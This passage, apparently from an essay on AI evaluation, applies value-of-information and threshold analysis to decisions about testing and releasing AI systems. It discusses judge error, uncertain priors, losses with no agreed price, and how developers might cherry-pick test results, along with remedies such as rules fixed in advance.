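In the earlier example, real conversations had a 4% failure rate and the judge mislabelled 6 of 200. The judge error is therefore 0.03, and the variance of the human labels is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If a human label costs 100 times as much as one from the judge, people should read about 19% of the conversations, which saves only 13% compared with using people alone. If the judge made 2 mistakes in 200 instead, people should read 6%, and the saving would be 64%. If the judge is wrong on more than about 3.8% of conversations, the evaluator should stop using it and pay people to label all of them.

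An evaluator can save more by having people label the cases where the judge is least certain. On Chatbot Arena data, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached the usual precision for about 40% of the usual budget. They had used votes on other models to learn when to trust the judge. Without such data, they first had to pay for labels on 200 examples, and gained less.

These savings make it easier to reach a given precision, but they don't necessarily lead to a better decision. If the company in the release example used this method to estimate how severe a failure would be, it would do less work to get an answer that wouldn't help it decide whether to release.

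### When the probabilities are guesses

The 20% chance of failure in the release example is a judgement, and different people would give different numbers. This is how the values change:

| Chance that the assumption fails | Best choice without a test | Value of certainty | Value of the 70% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% | Either | 9.0 | 5.4 |
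| 20% | Hold back | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 30% | Hold back | 7.0 | 0 |

Tests are most valuable to people who are nearly undecided. Someone who thinks failure is 30% likely would still gain a lot from certainty but nothing from this test, because a clean result would not persuade them to release.

The medical studies have the same problem. Much of the rise in EVPI from 0.0005 to 0.00125 probably comes from the flat prior in the 2024 paper, which in effect adds one death that the model caught and one that it missed. Calculated from the published counts, the model's average lead falls from 0.0020 to about 0.0002 with this change alone. Both versions still favour another study, but the 2024 version makes it look more than twice as valuable.

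One reply is that conventional methods also need a guess, since a standard sample-size formula requires an assumed value for the model's performance and then treats it as certain. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that being objective could mean stating the prior evidence openly instead of discarding it.

Threshold analysis, which finds the range of failure probabilities where the test is worth running, is often more useful than defending one probability. If the 70% test costs 1, it is worth running when the chance of failure is between about 3% and 22%. People who disagree about whether the chance of failure is 8% or 18% can still agree to run the test.

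### When a failure has no agreed price

Threshold analysis also works for losses, which can be harder to state than probabilities. With a 20% chance of failure, the 70% test has some value if the loss from a failure is between about 1.6 and 13 times the loss from holding back, so nobody has to settle on a ratio of exactly 10.

Zhang and Esposito take this approach to the interviewing agent. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, and in September the firm received about 428 fewer interview complaints than expected from its May pattern. Nobody knows how much of that reduction was due to the evaluations. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of the reduction. At $25, it would need to have caused 73%. Engineers can have an informed opinion about that share. The calculation is favourable to the programme, though, because the average reduction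 from June to September was much smaller than 428 and the costs leave out engineers' time.

Threshold analysis is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss from a failure is 10,000 instead of 100, a clean result justifies release only if the test catches more than 99.6% of failures. No realistic test of a complex system could be shown to do that, so no available test is worth running and the company should always hold back. The analysis then depends entirely on the guessed size of the loss and on the 20%.

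A company can respond by adding options between releasing and holding back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that can find software vulnerabilities, and includes a period in which only selected partners have access. It varies the assumed loss from delay across a range. For every new AI model it considered, early access for partners was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulated draws.

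Another approach avoids arguments about losses by not using prices. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for stopping when the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed is small enough. The rule builds on the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is roughly 12 in 1,000. Someone still has to decide what "small enough" means, and a 1% chance of a new formatting error matters far less than a 1% chance of a new way to delete a customer's database.

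### When the developer picks the test

A developer may bear only part of the loss from a failure. If a failure means a loss of 100 for the public but only 10 for the developer, releasing is always at least as good for the developer as holding back. Even a perfect test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, though it is worth 8 to everyone together. A developer who did an honest value-of-information analysis would decide against further testing, so whoever represents the public has to set the losses used in the calculation.

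A developer that does test can also choose which result to report. Suppose it runs three independent versions of the 70% test and reports only the most favourable result. A failing system is then caught only if all three tests catch it, which happens 34% of the time. Releasing based on the reported result has an expected loss of 13.8, compared with 8.2 for a single test reported honestly and 10 for no test. In the deception audit, a developer could have gained a similar advantage by choosing the most lenient judge.

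The usual remedy is to set the decision rule before anyone sees a result. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend naming the decision before designing the evaluation, then agreeing on the level at which an ability counts as dangerous. They accept that people will argue about the level, but want them to do so during the design stage, when nobody knows which side the result will favour.

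Khosravi and Huo show how this can work statistically with TEAM-DESIGN, which fixes and records every replay probability before anyone sees a replay. When they deliberately gave it a misleading pilot, it allocated the budget poorly, but its rate of false claims was 3.7%, still under the intended 5%.

Committing to a release rule in advance doesn't stop a developer from choosing a weak test. The 50% test would be worthless even if the company had announced months earlier that a clean result meant release. So the rule has to include a minimum detection rate, and someone other than the developer should check that the test meets it, for example by planting known failures and counting how many the test finds.
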